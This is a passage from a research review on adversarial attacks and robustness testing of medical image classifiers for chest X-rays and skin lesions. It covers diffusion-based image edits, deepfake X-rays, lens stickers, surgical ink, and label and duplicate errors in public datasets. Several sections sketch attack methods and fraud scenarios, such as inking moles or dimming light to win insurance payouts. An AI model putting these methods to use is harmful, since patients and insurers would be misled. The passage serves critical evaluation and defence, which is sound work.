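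A checksum, a hash that the original host publishes for a file, can help verify only exact copies. Shrinking an X-ray or saving it in another format changes its checksum even if nobody has tampered with it. To check a shrunken copy, a researcher would have to shrink some of the original images in the same way and compare the pixels. The table of labels also needs to be compared with the original, since a backdoor of this kind usually depends on false labels.

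The ISIC Archive is vulnerable in a different way, because many hospitals contribute to it. A checksum would show that a file had not changed since ISIC published it, but not that the contributor had been honest. Medical evidence for the diagnosis helps, though it protects better against mistakes than against fraud by someone at the hospital that supplies both image and diagnosis. To catch a planted trigger, a reviewer would have to look for unusual marks that appear with only one diagnosis or only in images from one contributor.

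A hospital can also train a suspect model further on clean images from a trusted source. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* examines this remedy. Measuring the model's accuracy on these images alone would not expose a well-made backdoor, because they would not contain the trigger.

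## Chest X-rays edited or generated by AI

Most of the attacks described so far add a faint pattern to an X-ray without changing the anatomy. An image generator can change the anatomy, for example by enlarging the heart, clouding part of a lung or removing a nodule, and the result may still look like an ordinary X-ray. A limit on how much each pixel can change therefore doesn't describe well what an attacker using a generator can do.

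### What the pixel limit guarantees

A small perturbation budget makes an attack hard to see. It also keeps the original label valid, because changing pixels by two brightness steps does not erase the signs of pneumonia from an X-ray. The tester can therefore treat any new answer from the classifier as a mistake.

The size of the pixel changes is a poor guide to whether an X-ray looks plausible. If a patient takes a slightly deeper breath, the edges of the ribs and heart move, and many pixels change by dozens of gray levels. A radiologist would see nothing odd, yet a budget of 2/255 excludes the image. Conversely, Pal and colleagues point out that gradient attacks can stay within a small budget while adding fine noise unrelated to anatomy or to how X-ray machines work.

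Someone trying to get an image past a doctor or an insurer only needs it to look plausible, so testing only small pixel changes misses many images they could use. Larger edits, however, can change the correct diagnosis. If a generator erases an effusion and the classifier then outputs "no finding", the classifier is right. Before counting an edited X-ray as a successful attack, the tester needs evidence that the correct diagnosis hasn't changed, or has to establish the new one.

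### Steering an image generator with a classifier

Pal's team attacked classifiers with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Such a diffusion model learns by looking at images with random noise added and predicting the noise, with a text description as a hint. The attack starts from a real X-ray, which an encoder compresses into a smaller set of numbers $z_0$. The program adds noise $\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original remains:

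$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The generator then estimates the noise, guided by the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", in which "t" is a made-up word. Subtracting the estimate $\hat{\epsilon}$ gives a cleaned-up version $\hat{z}_0$, which a decoder turns back into an X-ray. Substituting the first formula into the subtraction step shows what the attacker controls:

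$$\hat{z}_0 = z_0 + \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\,(\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon})$$

A perfect estimate would reproduce the original X-ray, apart from small compression losses. The attacker looks for a prompt that makes the estimate wrong in a way that helps the attack. He runs the classifier on the new X-ray and computes the gradient of the loss back through the classifier, the decoder and the generator to the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. He adjusts only the text encoder and repeats the process.

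The noise level works a little like a perturbation budget, because more noise allows larger edits. Lowering $\alpha_t$ from 0.9 to 0.5, which adds noise, raises the factor in front of the bracket from 1/3 to 1. Pal and colleagues do not report the noise level they used.

The adjusted prompt is a list of numbers with no readable meaning. The attacker never types an instruction such as "remove the effusion", so calling the attack "text-guided" could be misleading. It is a white-box attack, like PGD, because it uses the classifier's gradient.

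The team tested three networks on detecting atelectasis and on predicting fifteen labels at once. For the fifteen-label task, they added a penalty for visible differences from the original, as measured by a network trained on everyday photographs. They do not name the collection, but the labels they mention fit ChestX-ray14's fourteen diseases plus "no finding". The table gives AUROC.

| Task and network | Unaltered | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Diffusion attack |
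|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| Fifteen labels, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| Fifteen labels, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
| Fifteen labels, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

Pal and colleagues don't report a success rate, but the AUROC gives an upper limit for atelectasis, where an attack succeeds if the predicted probability ends up on the wrong side of 0.5. If this happens to both images in a pair of one diseased and one healthy X-ray, the healthy one gets the higher probability, so the pair is in the wrong order. DenseNet's AUROC of 0.389 means that about 61% of pairs were in the wrong order. If the attack worked equally well on diseased and healthy X-rays, DenseNet therefore misclassified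 at most 78% of them (0.78 × 0.78 ≈ 0.61), and ResNet at most 66%. These limits include the mistakes the networks made without any attack.

The diffusion attack was the most damaging in every row, but the team's PGD was as weak on atelectasis as on the fifteen labels. It barely affected two of the three atelectasis networks, and even FGSM lowered their AUROC slightly more. Ma's team had reduced accuracy to zero using PGD that changed each pixel by at most one brightness step. The comparison therefore doesn't show that diffusion attacks are stronger than a well-run PGD attack.

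The same doubt applies to the similarity scores. SSIM compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images and gives 1 if they are identical. LPIPS compares two images by the internal values of a neural network. FID also uses such values, but compares whole sets of images. Lower LPIPS and FID scores mean greater similarity.

| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.516 | 0.805 | 145.6 |
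| PGD | 0.812 | 0.608 | 86.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.849 | 0.240 | 62.6 |
| Diffusion | 0.908 | 0.167 | 51.2 |

The noise in the PGD images was visible, which suggests a perturbation budget well above one brightness step. A smaller budget would have improved PGD's scores. The diffusion attack also had an advantage because the team kept the successful version of each X-ray that was closest to the original. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three scores measures whether the disease is still there.

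Another weakness is the lack of a control with an ordinary prompt. Compressing an X-ray, adding noise and redrawing it may make a classifier less accurate even without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy came from the attack.

The team also tried some defences on the fifteen-label EfficientNet. Blurring the attacked images raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. Adversarial training with 75% attacked images raised it to 0.536, which is still close to guessing.

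### Did the diagnosis change?

Pal's team had a clinician read the attacked images to check that the disease was still there. The reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis task and 73.8% in the fifteen-label task. The paper gives the lower figure only in its abstract.

In the fifteen-label task, the edit changed what the clinician saw in about a quarter of the images. This is not surprising, because an edit succeeded in that task if the classifier missed every disease the patient had, and removing the signs of disease is one way to achieve that. In those cases the classifier may have been right about the new image. The 95.9% is more reassuring, but Pal and colleagues don't give the number of images or compare the result with how often the clinician changed a reading when shown the same unaltered X-ray twice. They apparently used one clinician, since they recommend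 repeating the check with several radiologists.

An unchanged reading also doesn't prove that the original label was right. A clinician might see no atelectasis in either version of an X-ray labelled "atelectasis". The reading would then count as unchanged, even though the clinician would agree with the attacked classifier's output of "no atelectasis".

### Rewriting the radiology report

*CoRPA*, by contrast, deliberately changes the clinical findings and changes the expected answer to match. The method requires X-rays with their radiology reports, so the team used MIMIC-CXR rather than ChestX-ray14. A consultant radiologist helped them group phrases in the reports into 17 clinical concepts, such as "nodule", "enlarged heart" and "pleural fluid", each linked to one of six classes. A program records which concepts appear in a report and alters the list in one of two ways.

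A same-disease change swaps one sign of the patient's disease for another. For example, in a report of pleural effusion, the program may replace the sentence about fluid with one about a meniscus sign, the curved upper edge that fluid forms against the chest wall. The correct answer is still "effusion". The other change adds a sign of a second disease, such as infection, and the classifier must then rank both diseases as its top two to be correct. The program edits the report by removing and inserting sentences, and Stable Diffusion generates an X-ray from the new text. The team made four such images for each of 3,590 test X-rays.

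Averaged over seven networks, the attack succeeded on 47.3% of the same-disease images and 88.2% of the images with a second disease, or 80.1% overall. The second figure is much less alarming than it looks, because a network that ranked the six classes at random would pick the right two only one time in fifteen and so "fail" 93.3% of the time.

The rule also makes little sense for healthy patients. As described, when the program adds a disease to a healthy patient's report, the network has to rank both "healthy" and the new disease in its top two. A network that correctly ranked the new disease first and another disease second would count as fooled. Based on the class counts, more than half of the second-disease images started from healthy patients.

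Even a sensible expected answer is correct only if the generated X-ray shows what the text described. The team describe no check by a radiologist and no control images generated from unaltered reports. The networks' average AUROCs were between 0.65 and 0.85 on real X-rays and between 0.52 and 0.55 on generated ones. If many generated X-rays did not show the findings in the text, that could explain why good and poor networks scored so similarly on them. The generator also works from the text alone, so it produces a new picture rather than an altered X-ray of the patient.

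### Checking and restricting the edits

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe a program that adds a named disease to a real X-ray. A radiologist and a radiology resident each assessed 400 edited X-rays without knowing which disease the program had been told to add. They judged 93% realistic. For six diseases, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of cases. Nodules appeared in only 70% and emphysema in 76%, so the team dropped both from the later tests.

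The readers also found unrequested changes. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the X-rays to which the program had added oedema, and in 35% to 50% of those to which it had added other diseases. A classifier that reports an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) on these images is often right, but a tester who used the editing instruction as the correct label would count the report as an error.

Cooke's team then ran four existing models on normal X-rays before and after an edit that added one disease. The edit raised the scores for other diseases too. In one model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other diseases tested by 20 to 58 percentile points. A model trained only on ChestX-ray14 showed less of this effect. Higher scores for unrelated diseases such as hernia are better evidence of a classifier error than higher scores for cardiomegaly, because the readers mostly found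 no unrelated diseases in the edited X-rays. But Cooke's team warns that edits may leave traces that people can't see. A classifier could be reacting to those traces, as it would to an adversarial perturbation, rather than to the added disease.

Another way to control the diagnosis is to restrict where the generator may work. Diffusion models learn which things occur together, so a request to remove a pneumothorax may also remove the chest drain that doctors inserted to treat it. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, prevent this with two masks. The "edit" mask marks where the generator should follow the prompt, and the "keep" mask marks what must stay. After each denoising step, the program restores the protected area from the original:

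$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow m_{keep} \odot \hat{x}_{t-1} + (1 - m_{keep}) \odot x_{t-1}$$

Here $m_{keep}$ is 1 inside the protected area and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies position by position, and $\hat{x}_{t-1}$ is the original image at the same noise level. Outside both masks, the generator may make small adjustments to avoid a visible seam. Removing the pneumothorax but leaving the drain in place changed the correct answer, but a classifier still reported pneumothorax because it had learned to use the drain as a sign of it.

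An attack like Pal's could reverse the method by placing a "keep" mask over the disease. The ChestX-ray14 images with hand-drawn disease boxes would be enough for a small test. A radiologist would still have to check that the generator had not added signs of a new disease outside the box.

### Can radiologists recognise generated X-rays?

In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (*Radiology*, volume 318, March 2026), Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues tested whether radiologists can tell AI-generated X-rays from real ones. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 264 images, half of them generated. Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reproduces the abstract.

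The first 154 images showed various parts of the body, and GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, generated the fakes. The radiologists assessed image quality and gave diagnoses without knowing the purpose of the study. Seven of the seventeen (41%) noticed on their own that some images were AI-generated. After the team told the radiologists this, they sorted real from generated images with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

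The other 110 images were chest X-rays, with fakes from RoentGen, a generator built for chest X-rays. Radiologists' average accuracy was 70%. The publisher's press release, RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), gives accuracy on these images as "62% to 78%". According to the abstract, that is the 95% confidence interval around the 70%, although in the press release it reads like the range from the worst radiologist to the best.

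This study tested whether people and four general-purpose AI models could tell real X-rays from generated ones. It did not test whether generated X-rays can fool a diagnostic classifier. A generated X-ray of pneumonia may well show pneumonia, and a classifier that reports it is then right about the image, even though the image is not of the patient's chest. Such an image could support a false insurance claim or, if someone planted it on a hospital's network, lead to the wrong treatment.

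Fake X-rays made by editing a real one are harder to spot than those generated from text alone. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer general-purpose generators, which made X-rays of four diseases from either a text description alone or a description and a normal X-ray. Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the text-only fakes but only 34.0% of those based on a normal X-ray. They also wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. When the radiologists saw a fake they had missed next to a real X-ray of the same disease, they picked out the fake about 80% of the time, but a doctor or an insurer would rarely have such a pair.

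These edited X-rays may also weaken the check that Finlayson's team proposed, in which an insurer compares a new image with the patient's earlier ones, because a patient could have a generator add disease to his own normal X-ray. Wang's team warned of this kind of fraud but did not test whether an edited X-ray would still match the earlier ones.

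## Physical and photographic changes to skin-lesion images

Ink beside a mole, a sticker on the lens, a dimmer lamp and a tilted camera all alter the image that reaches the classifier, even before any software processes the photograph.

To test such changes, some researchers use an optimiser to search for the most damaging one, some add random blur or noise, and some compare ordinary photographs of the same lesion. The terms they use don't always make clear which method they used. *Assessing Robustness of Deep learning Methods in Dermatological Workflow* (2020) uses "adversarial examples" for images with simulated motion blur and shot noise (the grain of a dim photograph), which are ordinary corruptions. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali's team instead used optimised attacks to judge how models cope with noisy, unusual or ambiguous images. A model can pass one kind of test and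 fail another, so the results are not interchangeable.

### Ink on the skin

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested how surgical ink affects Moleanalyzer Pro, a commercial melanoma classifier. The study used three sets of images of the same 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 benign moles): one without ink, one with ink on the skin around the lesion, and one with the inked images cropped to remove the ink.

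| Images | Melanomas detected (sensitivity) | Moles classified as benign (specificity) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The classifier correctly classified 90 of the 107 moles as benign without ink and only 49 with it. The ink caused false alarms on at least 41 harmless moles. It did not cause the classifier to miss any melanomas, and the AUROC fell only slightly, so the classifier still ranked most melanomas above most moles. The ink mainly raised the scores, and a higher threshold for inked images would probably have avoided many of the false alarms.

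Cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. The classifier labeled 104 moles benign in the cropped images, 14 more than in the images that never had ink. Cropping also removes surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame, so the framing of a photograph seems to affect the result too.

Doctors often mark suspicious lesions before removing them, so ink may have appeared more often with melanoma in the training images and become a shortcut, as rulers can. Nikulins's team deliberately created a similar association using false labels.

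The result is relevant to Finlayson's example of a dermatologist who wants an insurer to pay for unnecessary operations. He would need only a surgical pen, and ink around a mole he plans to remove would look normal to an auditor. Winkler's team did not search for the most effective shape or position of the ink, so their figures are not a worst case.

### A sticker on the lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, proposed altering the camera instead of the object in front of it. A sticker on the lens affects every photograph, so it works like a universal perturbation. It gives the attacker less control than a digital attack, because the sticker is too close to the lens to be in focus and each printed dot becomes a soft, faint blob. A simple model of one dot is

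$$x'_i = (1 - a_i)\,x_i + a_i c$$

Here $x_i$ is the original value of pixel $i$, $c$ is the colour of the dot, and $a_i$ is its opacity, which decreases from the centre of the dot to its edge. The attacker can choose the colour, size and position of each dot, but cannot set pixels individually.

In *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable to physical camera-based adversarial attacks*, Oda and Takemoto (2025) attacked phone apps by attaching a transparent sticker with an optimised pattern to the phone's camera. They tested three apps without access to the apps' code, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Skin Cancer Detection Apps Shown Vulnerable to Camera Sticker Hacks, Study Finds*. The attack success rate reached 50% to 80% across the apps, and they found melanoma images more vulnerable than mole images in every app.

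This is stronger evidence of a practical threat than most of the digital attacks, because the altered image passed through a real camera and a finished product. The results for melanomas and moles may differ because the sticker pushes every image towards "benign", as a universal perturbation can. That would change the answer for melanomas but leave most moles correctly classified.

It is less clear who would use such a sticker. Someone checking a mole on their own phone has no reason to fool the app, so an attacker would need access to another person's phone or a clinic's shared camera. A dishonest clinician could also use one on the clinic's camera, but ink might be enough if the aim is to make moles look malignant.

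### Several photographs of one mole

A model's diagnosis can also change without deliberate interference. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues trained networks to distinguish melanomas from moles. Their main model, Model A, averaged the predictions of five networks trained on images from a veterans' hospital in San Francisco, ISIC and two other collections. It did about as well as dermatologists or better on three sets of test images.

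One of these sets consisted of 101 lesions that doctors at the veterans' hospital had photographed for remote consultation. The team set the model's threshold at a melanoma probability of 20.9%, which gave it about the same sensitivity as the 14 dermatologists who judged the images. Seventy-nine lesions had several photographs from the same visit, and the model called 24 of these lesions (30%) melanoma in one photograph and benign in another. With so few lesions, the true rate could be about ten percentage points higher or lower.

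The team then rotated the test images, flipped them horizontally and changed their brightness and contrast. On the same set, at least one of these changes reversed the diagnosis for 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%). Across all the test sets, the changes produced wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions. This surprised Young and colleagues because the model had been trained on the same kinds of alteration. They point out that an image can be rotated by any angle, but training can include only some angles.

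A single alteration usually had little effect. On the three sets that dermatologists had also judged, the median change in the predicted probability was 1.4 percentage points. But a lesion counted as unstable if even one alteration moved its predicted probability across the threshold. The 15.8% therefore reflects the worst result from several alterations to each lesion, and the chance that one random alteration changes a diagnosis must be lower. Some of the changed diagnoses also corrected a mistake.

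The 30% for repeated photographs also depends on how many photographs each lesion had, since each extra photograph is another chance for a different answer. It isn't directly comparable with the 15.8%, which comes from a different number of lesions and a different number of images per lesion.

In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2021) trained three common networks to separate melanomas from moles in dermoscopic images. They tested the networks on one set of images with artificial changes, such as rotation and zoom, and another with several real photographs of each lesion. All three networks were unstable on both sets.

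Maron's team also tested three remedies. Extra data augmentation adds more altered images to the training set. Test-time augmentation runs the network on several altered copies of an image and combines the answers. Anti-aliasing smooths the network's internal image before shrinking it, so a slight shift of the lesion has less effect. All three made the networks more stable without reducing performance, but the gains on real repeated photographs were minor. A developer who tested only artificial rotations and zooms would therefore overestimate how much these remedies help in a clinic.

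Test-time augmentation did not improve the AUROC in Young's study. This is compatible with Maron's result, because a model can give more consistent answers without getting better at ranking melanomas above moles.

### Corrupted versions of a test set

*A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* (Maron, Schlager and colleagues, 2021) describes a public benchmark that the same group built. Its images come from Munich, not from ISIC, so models trained on ISIC images can be tested on a separate collection. The basic set, SAM, has 319 dermoscopic images of 194 melanomas and 125 moles, all confirmed by biopsy. SAM-C contains artificially degraded versions of these images, and SAM-P contains versions with small changes, to test whether the diagnosis stays the same. All four networks the team tested were susceptible to both kinds of change.

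The team did not release the correct diagnoses, and asks researchers to submit their models' answers for scoring. This stops developers from tuning a model to the test, but it also makes adversarial testing harder, because attacks that raise a model's loss normally need the correct label. Researchers can still count how often a model's answer changes between versions of an image in SAM-P without labels. A low count alone does not show that a model can distinguish melanoma from other lesions, because a model that calls everything melanoma never changes its answer and is right on 61% of SAM.

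Results from different corruption tests are hard to compare. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, who built a corruption benchmark for many types of medical image, note that earlier studies each covered one type and used different measures. Some report accuracy on the corrupted images, and others report an error rate adjusted in one of several ways.

### One melanoma, three kinds of change

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, separate worst-case robustness from what they call probabilistic robustness. Attacks such as PGD test worst-case robustness. In *Reversing Skin Cancer Adversarial Examples by Multiscale Diffusive and Denoising Aggregation Mechanism* (2022), for example, six attacks each take 100 steps on ISIC 2019 images, with perturbation budgets of up to 6/255. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the model still gives the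 correct answer $y$ after a random change $\delta$ drawn from some distribution $D$:

$$R(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim D}\left[f(x+\delta) = y\right]$$

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a linear classifier gives a melanoma a probability of 60% and the threshold is 31%, which Young's team used for a set of dermoscopic images. In log-odds, the score is 0.41 and the threshold is −0.80, so a change must lower the score by about 1.21 to make the classifier miss the melanoma. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each value has a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, with slightly more positive weights than negative, so that the weights add up to 7.5.

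| Change to the image | Change in score | New probability | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, every value up or down by 3 steps | about ±0.005 | 60% | Melanoma |
| Optimised pattern, every value up or down by 3 steps | −1.77 | 20% | Benign |
| Whole image darker by 25 steps | −0.74 | 42% | Melanoma |
| Whole image darker by 50 steps | −1.47 | 26% | Benign |

The random changes nearly cancel out, so a tester could try millions of random patterns without seeing a failure. The classifier's probabilistic robustness to this noise is practically 100%, yet it fails the worst-case test with changes of the same strength.

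Darkening the image moves all the values in the same direction, so its effects do not cancel as completely as those of random noise, even though nobody has optimised it. In this example, the classifier stops detecting the melanoma once the image is about 41 steps darker, which a dishonest doctor could achieve by dimming the lamp. If a clinic's lighting varied evenly between 60 steps darker and 60 steps lighter, the classifier would detect this melanoma in about 84% of photographs. With three independent photographs, it would have about a 41% chance of missing the melanoma in at least one.

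Zhang and colleagues argue that probabilistic robustness is the more practical measure for medicine. They tested it on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of bowel tissue. A ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the unaltered images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 40.2% under motion blur, and 62.8% and 76.8% under the two directions of brightness change.

Their argument is sound for a clinic that worries about poor photographs, but not for attacks, because an attacker does not choose changes at random. The result also depends on $D$, since a tester who chooses severe blur will get a lower figure than one who chooses mild blur. A clinic can therefore learn little from the figure unless $D$ resembles the photographs taken there. Repeated photographs of the same lesions, like those in Young's study, are probably the best way to estimate $D$.

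### Newer models on routine images

A 2026 study tested skin-lesion models on images with the variable quality of routine practice and deliberately included rare and difficult lesions, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. The models were an older convolutional network and two versions of PanDerm, a large model pretrained for dermatology. One version used only the dermoscopic image, and the other also used an ordinary clinical photograph and information about the case.

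According to ReachMD, the study had 1,117 cases and 652 physician readers. The physicians chose the correct diagnostic category out of nine 65.9% of the time on average. Those with more than ten years of experience averaged 74.2%, higher than any of the three AI systems.

These figures do not show how much of the difficulty came from the photographs, because rare lesions are hard to diagnose even in a perfect image. To measure this, the researchers would need at least two photographs of each lesion, taken under different conditions. Such differences affect ordinary clinical photographs more than dermoscopic ones. In *Skin Cancer Classification With Deep Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) name lighting and camera angle as sources of considerable error in clinical photographs.

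## Errors in labels, duplicate images and shortcuts

To score an attack, a tester compares the classifier's outputs with the labels that came with the images. The score is misleading if many labels are wrong, if the classifier was trained on the test images, or if it relies on something in the picture other than the disease. All three problems occur in ChestX-ray14 and the ISIC sets. Some make a classifier look more robust than it is, and others make it look less so.

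### What radiologists see in the labelled images

*Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) checked the NIH labels against the X-rays, whereas the NIH team had checked them against the text of radiology reports. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, drew 50 images at random for each of the fourteen diseases and for "no finding", and judged whether the label fitted. He first accepted any image that could plausibly show the finding, then applied a stricter rule closer to clinical practice. The last column gives the share of labels that the NIH team had found correct on the OpenI reports.

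| Label | Correct, lenient rule | Correct, strict rule | Correct by report text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Effusion | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Cardiomegaly | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Infiltration | 66% | 36% | 74% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | – |
| No finding | 76% | 62% | 87% |

With 50 images per label and a single reader, most of these figures are uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. The audit also covers only the labels an image has, so it doesn't show how often the software missed a disease, although Oakden-Rayner noticed many hernias without a label.

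The emphysema result arose because the software matched the word without distinguishing between two conditions. In 86% of the images with that label, he saw subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, rather than the lung disease. For most other labels, he blames the reports, because radiologists don't list everything they see. They may write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray, or leave out a finding that the referring doctor already knows about.

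Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, ran a similar audit on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but not ChestX-ray14. Two radiologists each looked at 120 images per collection and agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. At least one radiologist disagreed with the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and in 64 of those the original report supported the radiologist. Better text-mining software could therefore correct many of CheXpert's errors. It would help less with ChestX-ray14 if Oakden-Rayner is right that the reports themselves are incomplete. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, so no audit of this kind can give an exact error rate.

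The ISIC labels rest on better evidence, but the checking was quick. For the 2020 set, expert reviewers looked at images in groups of 30 with the same diagnosis and picked out any that seemed wrong. According to Rotemberg and colleagues, the reviewers needed about four seconds for a group with one suspicious image, and the team removed 2.7% of the images reviewed. A check like this finds obvious mistakes but would rarely find a melanoma that looks like a harmless mole.

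### What wrong labels do to a robustness score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, each labelled "disease" or "healthy", and 10% of the labels are wrong. A model gives the clinically right answer on 90% of the images, and its mistakes are independent of the label errors.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model clinically right | 810 (counted as correct) | 90 (counted as errors) |
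| Model clinically wrong | 90 (counted as errors) | 10 (counted as correct) |

The measured accuracy is 82%, because the tester counts 810 right answers plus 10 wrong answers that happen to match a wrong label. More generally, for a clinical accuracy $a$ and a label error rate $e$, the measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

Even a perfect model would score only 90% here.

The tester then runs an attack that tries to move each output away from its label, and it always succeeds. It changes the 820 outputs that matched their labels and leaves alone the other 180, which already count as errors. Measured robust accuracy is 0%, but the model is still clinically right on 100 images, or 10%. The attack turned 10 clinically wrong answers into right ones and left unchanged the 90 right answers that were counted as errors.

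Random label errors therefore lower both scores in this example. An attacker who knew the true diagnoses would also attack the 100 images in the remaining 10%, so that 10% is no protection.

Real label errors are often systematic, and systematic errors can raise a score. If the training and test labels both confuse emphysema with air under the skin, a network that learns to recognise air under the skin will score well on "emphysema". An attack that removes the emphysema label counts as a success, although in most cases it has corrected the diagnosis. Something similar happens with skin lesions. *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets* (Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Hekler and co-authors in which a network trained on dermatologists' majority opinions scored 75.0% when the test labels were also majority opinions, but 64.2% when they came from biopsies.

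Wrong labels in the training set may also make a network easier to attack. Many ChestX-ray14 patients were probably in intensive care and had daily X-rays that changed little. If one radiologist mentioned an effusion and the next wrote "no change", two nearly identical images could end up with different labels. Konz and Mazurowski's argument implies that such pairs make a classifier more fragile, but nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is in ChestX-ray14.

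### Duplicates in the ISIC challenge sets

Cassidy's team compared the files from the 2016 to 2020 ISIC challenges. They removed duplicates from the older training sets first, so an image that appeared in several years usually remained only in the newest set.

| Training set | Images | Removed as duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 900 | 826 |
| 2017 | 2,000 | 801 |
| 2018 | 10,015 | 10,015 |
| 2019 | 25,331 | 2,235 |
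| 2020 | 33,126 | 433 |

Most of the 14,310 duplicates exist because ISIC reused its entire 2018 set of 10,015 images in 2019. Duplicates are a minor problem for a researcher who uses a single year's set and keeps the official split between training and test images. Cassidy and colleagues found three files in both the training and test images in 2016, two in 2017, and none in later years.

Duplicate images become a problem when researchers combine ISIC datasets from different years. The 2019 training set contains smaller copies of 594 of the 600 test images from 2017, so anyone who trains on the 2019 set and tests on the 2017 set is testing almost entirely on training images. Of 35 well-known papers that Cassidy's team surveyed, 22 used more than one dataset, and only five of the 35 mentioned removing duplicates.

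It is hard to isolate how much this inflates accuracy. *An interpretable imbalanced semi-supervised deep learning framework for improving differential diagnosis* (2022) reports an average accuracy of 97.9% on the 2018 to 2020 sets with duplicates and 94.1% without them, which means the error rate nearly tripled. But removing the duplicates also took 11,542 images out of the training sets, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from having less training data.

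Duplicates shared between the training and test sets affect a robustness score differently depending on whether the paper tests an attack or a defence. An undefended network's accuracy usually falls to about 0% under white-box PGD, whether or not it was trained on the test images. Duplicates then raise only the accuracy before the attack, so the attack appears to do more damage. In a test of adversarial training, duplicates make the defence look better, because the network was trained to resist attacks on those same images. Suppose a defended network withstands an attack on 70% of the images it trained on but only 40% of new ones. If a fifth of the test images are duplicates, its measured robust accuracy is 46%.

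Duplicates can also distort a black-box test. A surrogate trained on the 2018 set and a target trained on the 2019 set share 10,015 training images, though they appear to have been trained on different data. Bortsova's team found on chest X-rays that such overlap can make an attack more effective, so a tester could easily overestimate what an outside attacker would achieve.

The 425 identical images in the 2020 training set, which came from a clerical error, are a smaller problem. If they form 425 pairs and someone splits the set at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, about 136 pairs will have one image in each part. About 2% of the test images will then have a duplicate among the training images.

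### Different images of the same patient or lesion

Different photographs of the same mole can reveal the answer to a test image almost as well as identical files can. In the 2019 training set, the 23,247 images with a lesion number show only 11,848 lesions. A random split will often put photographs of the same mole in both the training and test sets. Cassidy and colleagues deliberately kept such images because they differ in magnification, angle and lighting. ISIC now hosts their balanced selection of 9,810 images, which it lists as covering 6,558 lesions and 1,513 patients. Anyone who splits this "clean" set still has to keep all images of each lesion, and preferably of each patient, in the same subset.

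The same problem is larger in ChestX-ray14. By Oakden-Rayner's count, 43% of the patients have more than one X-ray, and these patients account for 84% of the images. A tenth of the images come from 151 patients with more than 50 X-rays each.

These counts give a rough idea of how often a random split puts one patient's X-rays in both the training and test sets. Asgari Taghanaki's team used about 85% of the images for training. If a patient in the test set had one other X-ray, there was therefore an 85% chance that it was in the training set. With five or more others, the chance that at least one was in the training set was nearly 100%. If the 200 X-rays the team attacked were a random sample, about 160 or more came from patients who also had X-rays in the training set.

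Repeated images also make a result look more precise than it is. A hundred daily X-rays of one patient in intensive care don't provide a hundred independent tests, so the usual margin of error for robust accuracy is too narrow even when no patient appears in both the training and test sets.

Researchers still split datasets by image. *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets* (2026) splits the 2017 ISIC set this way and warns that its accuracy figures may be too high as a result.

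### How an attack can use a shortcut

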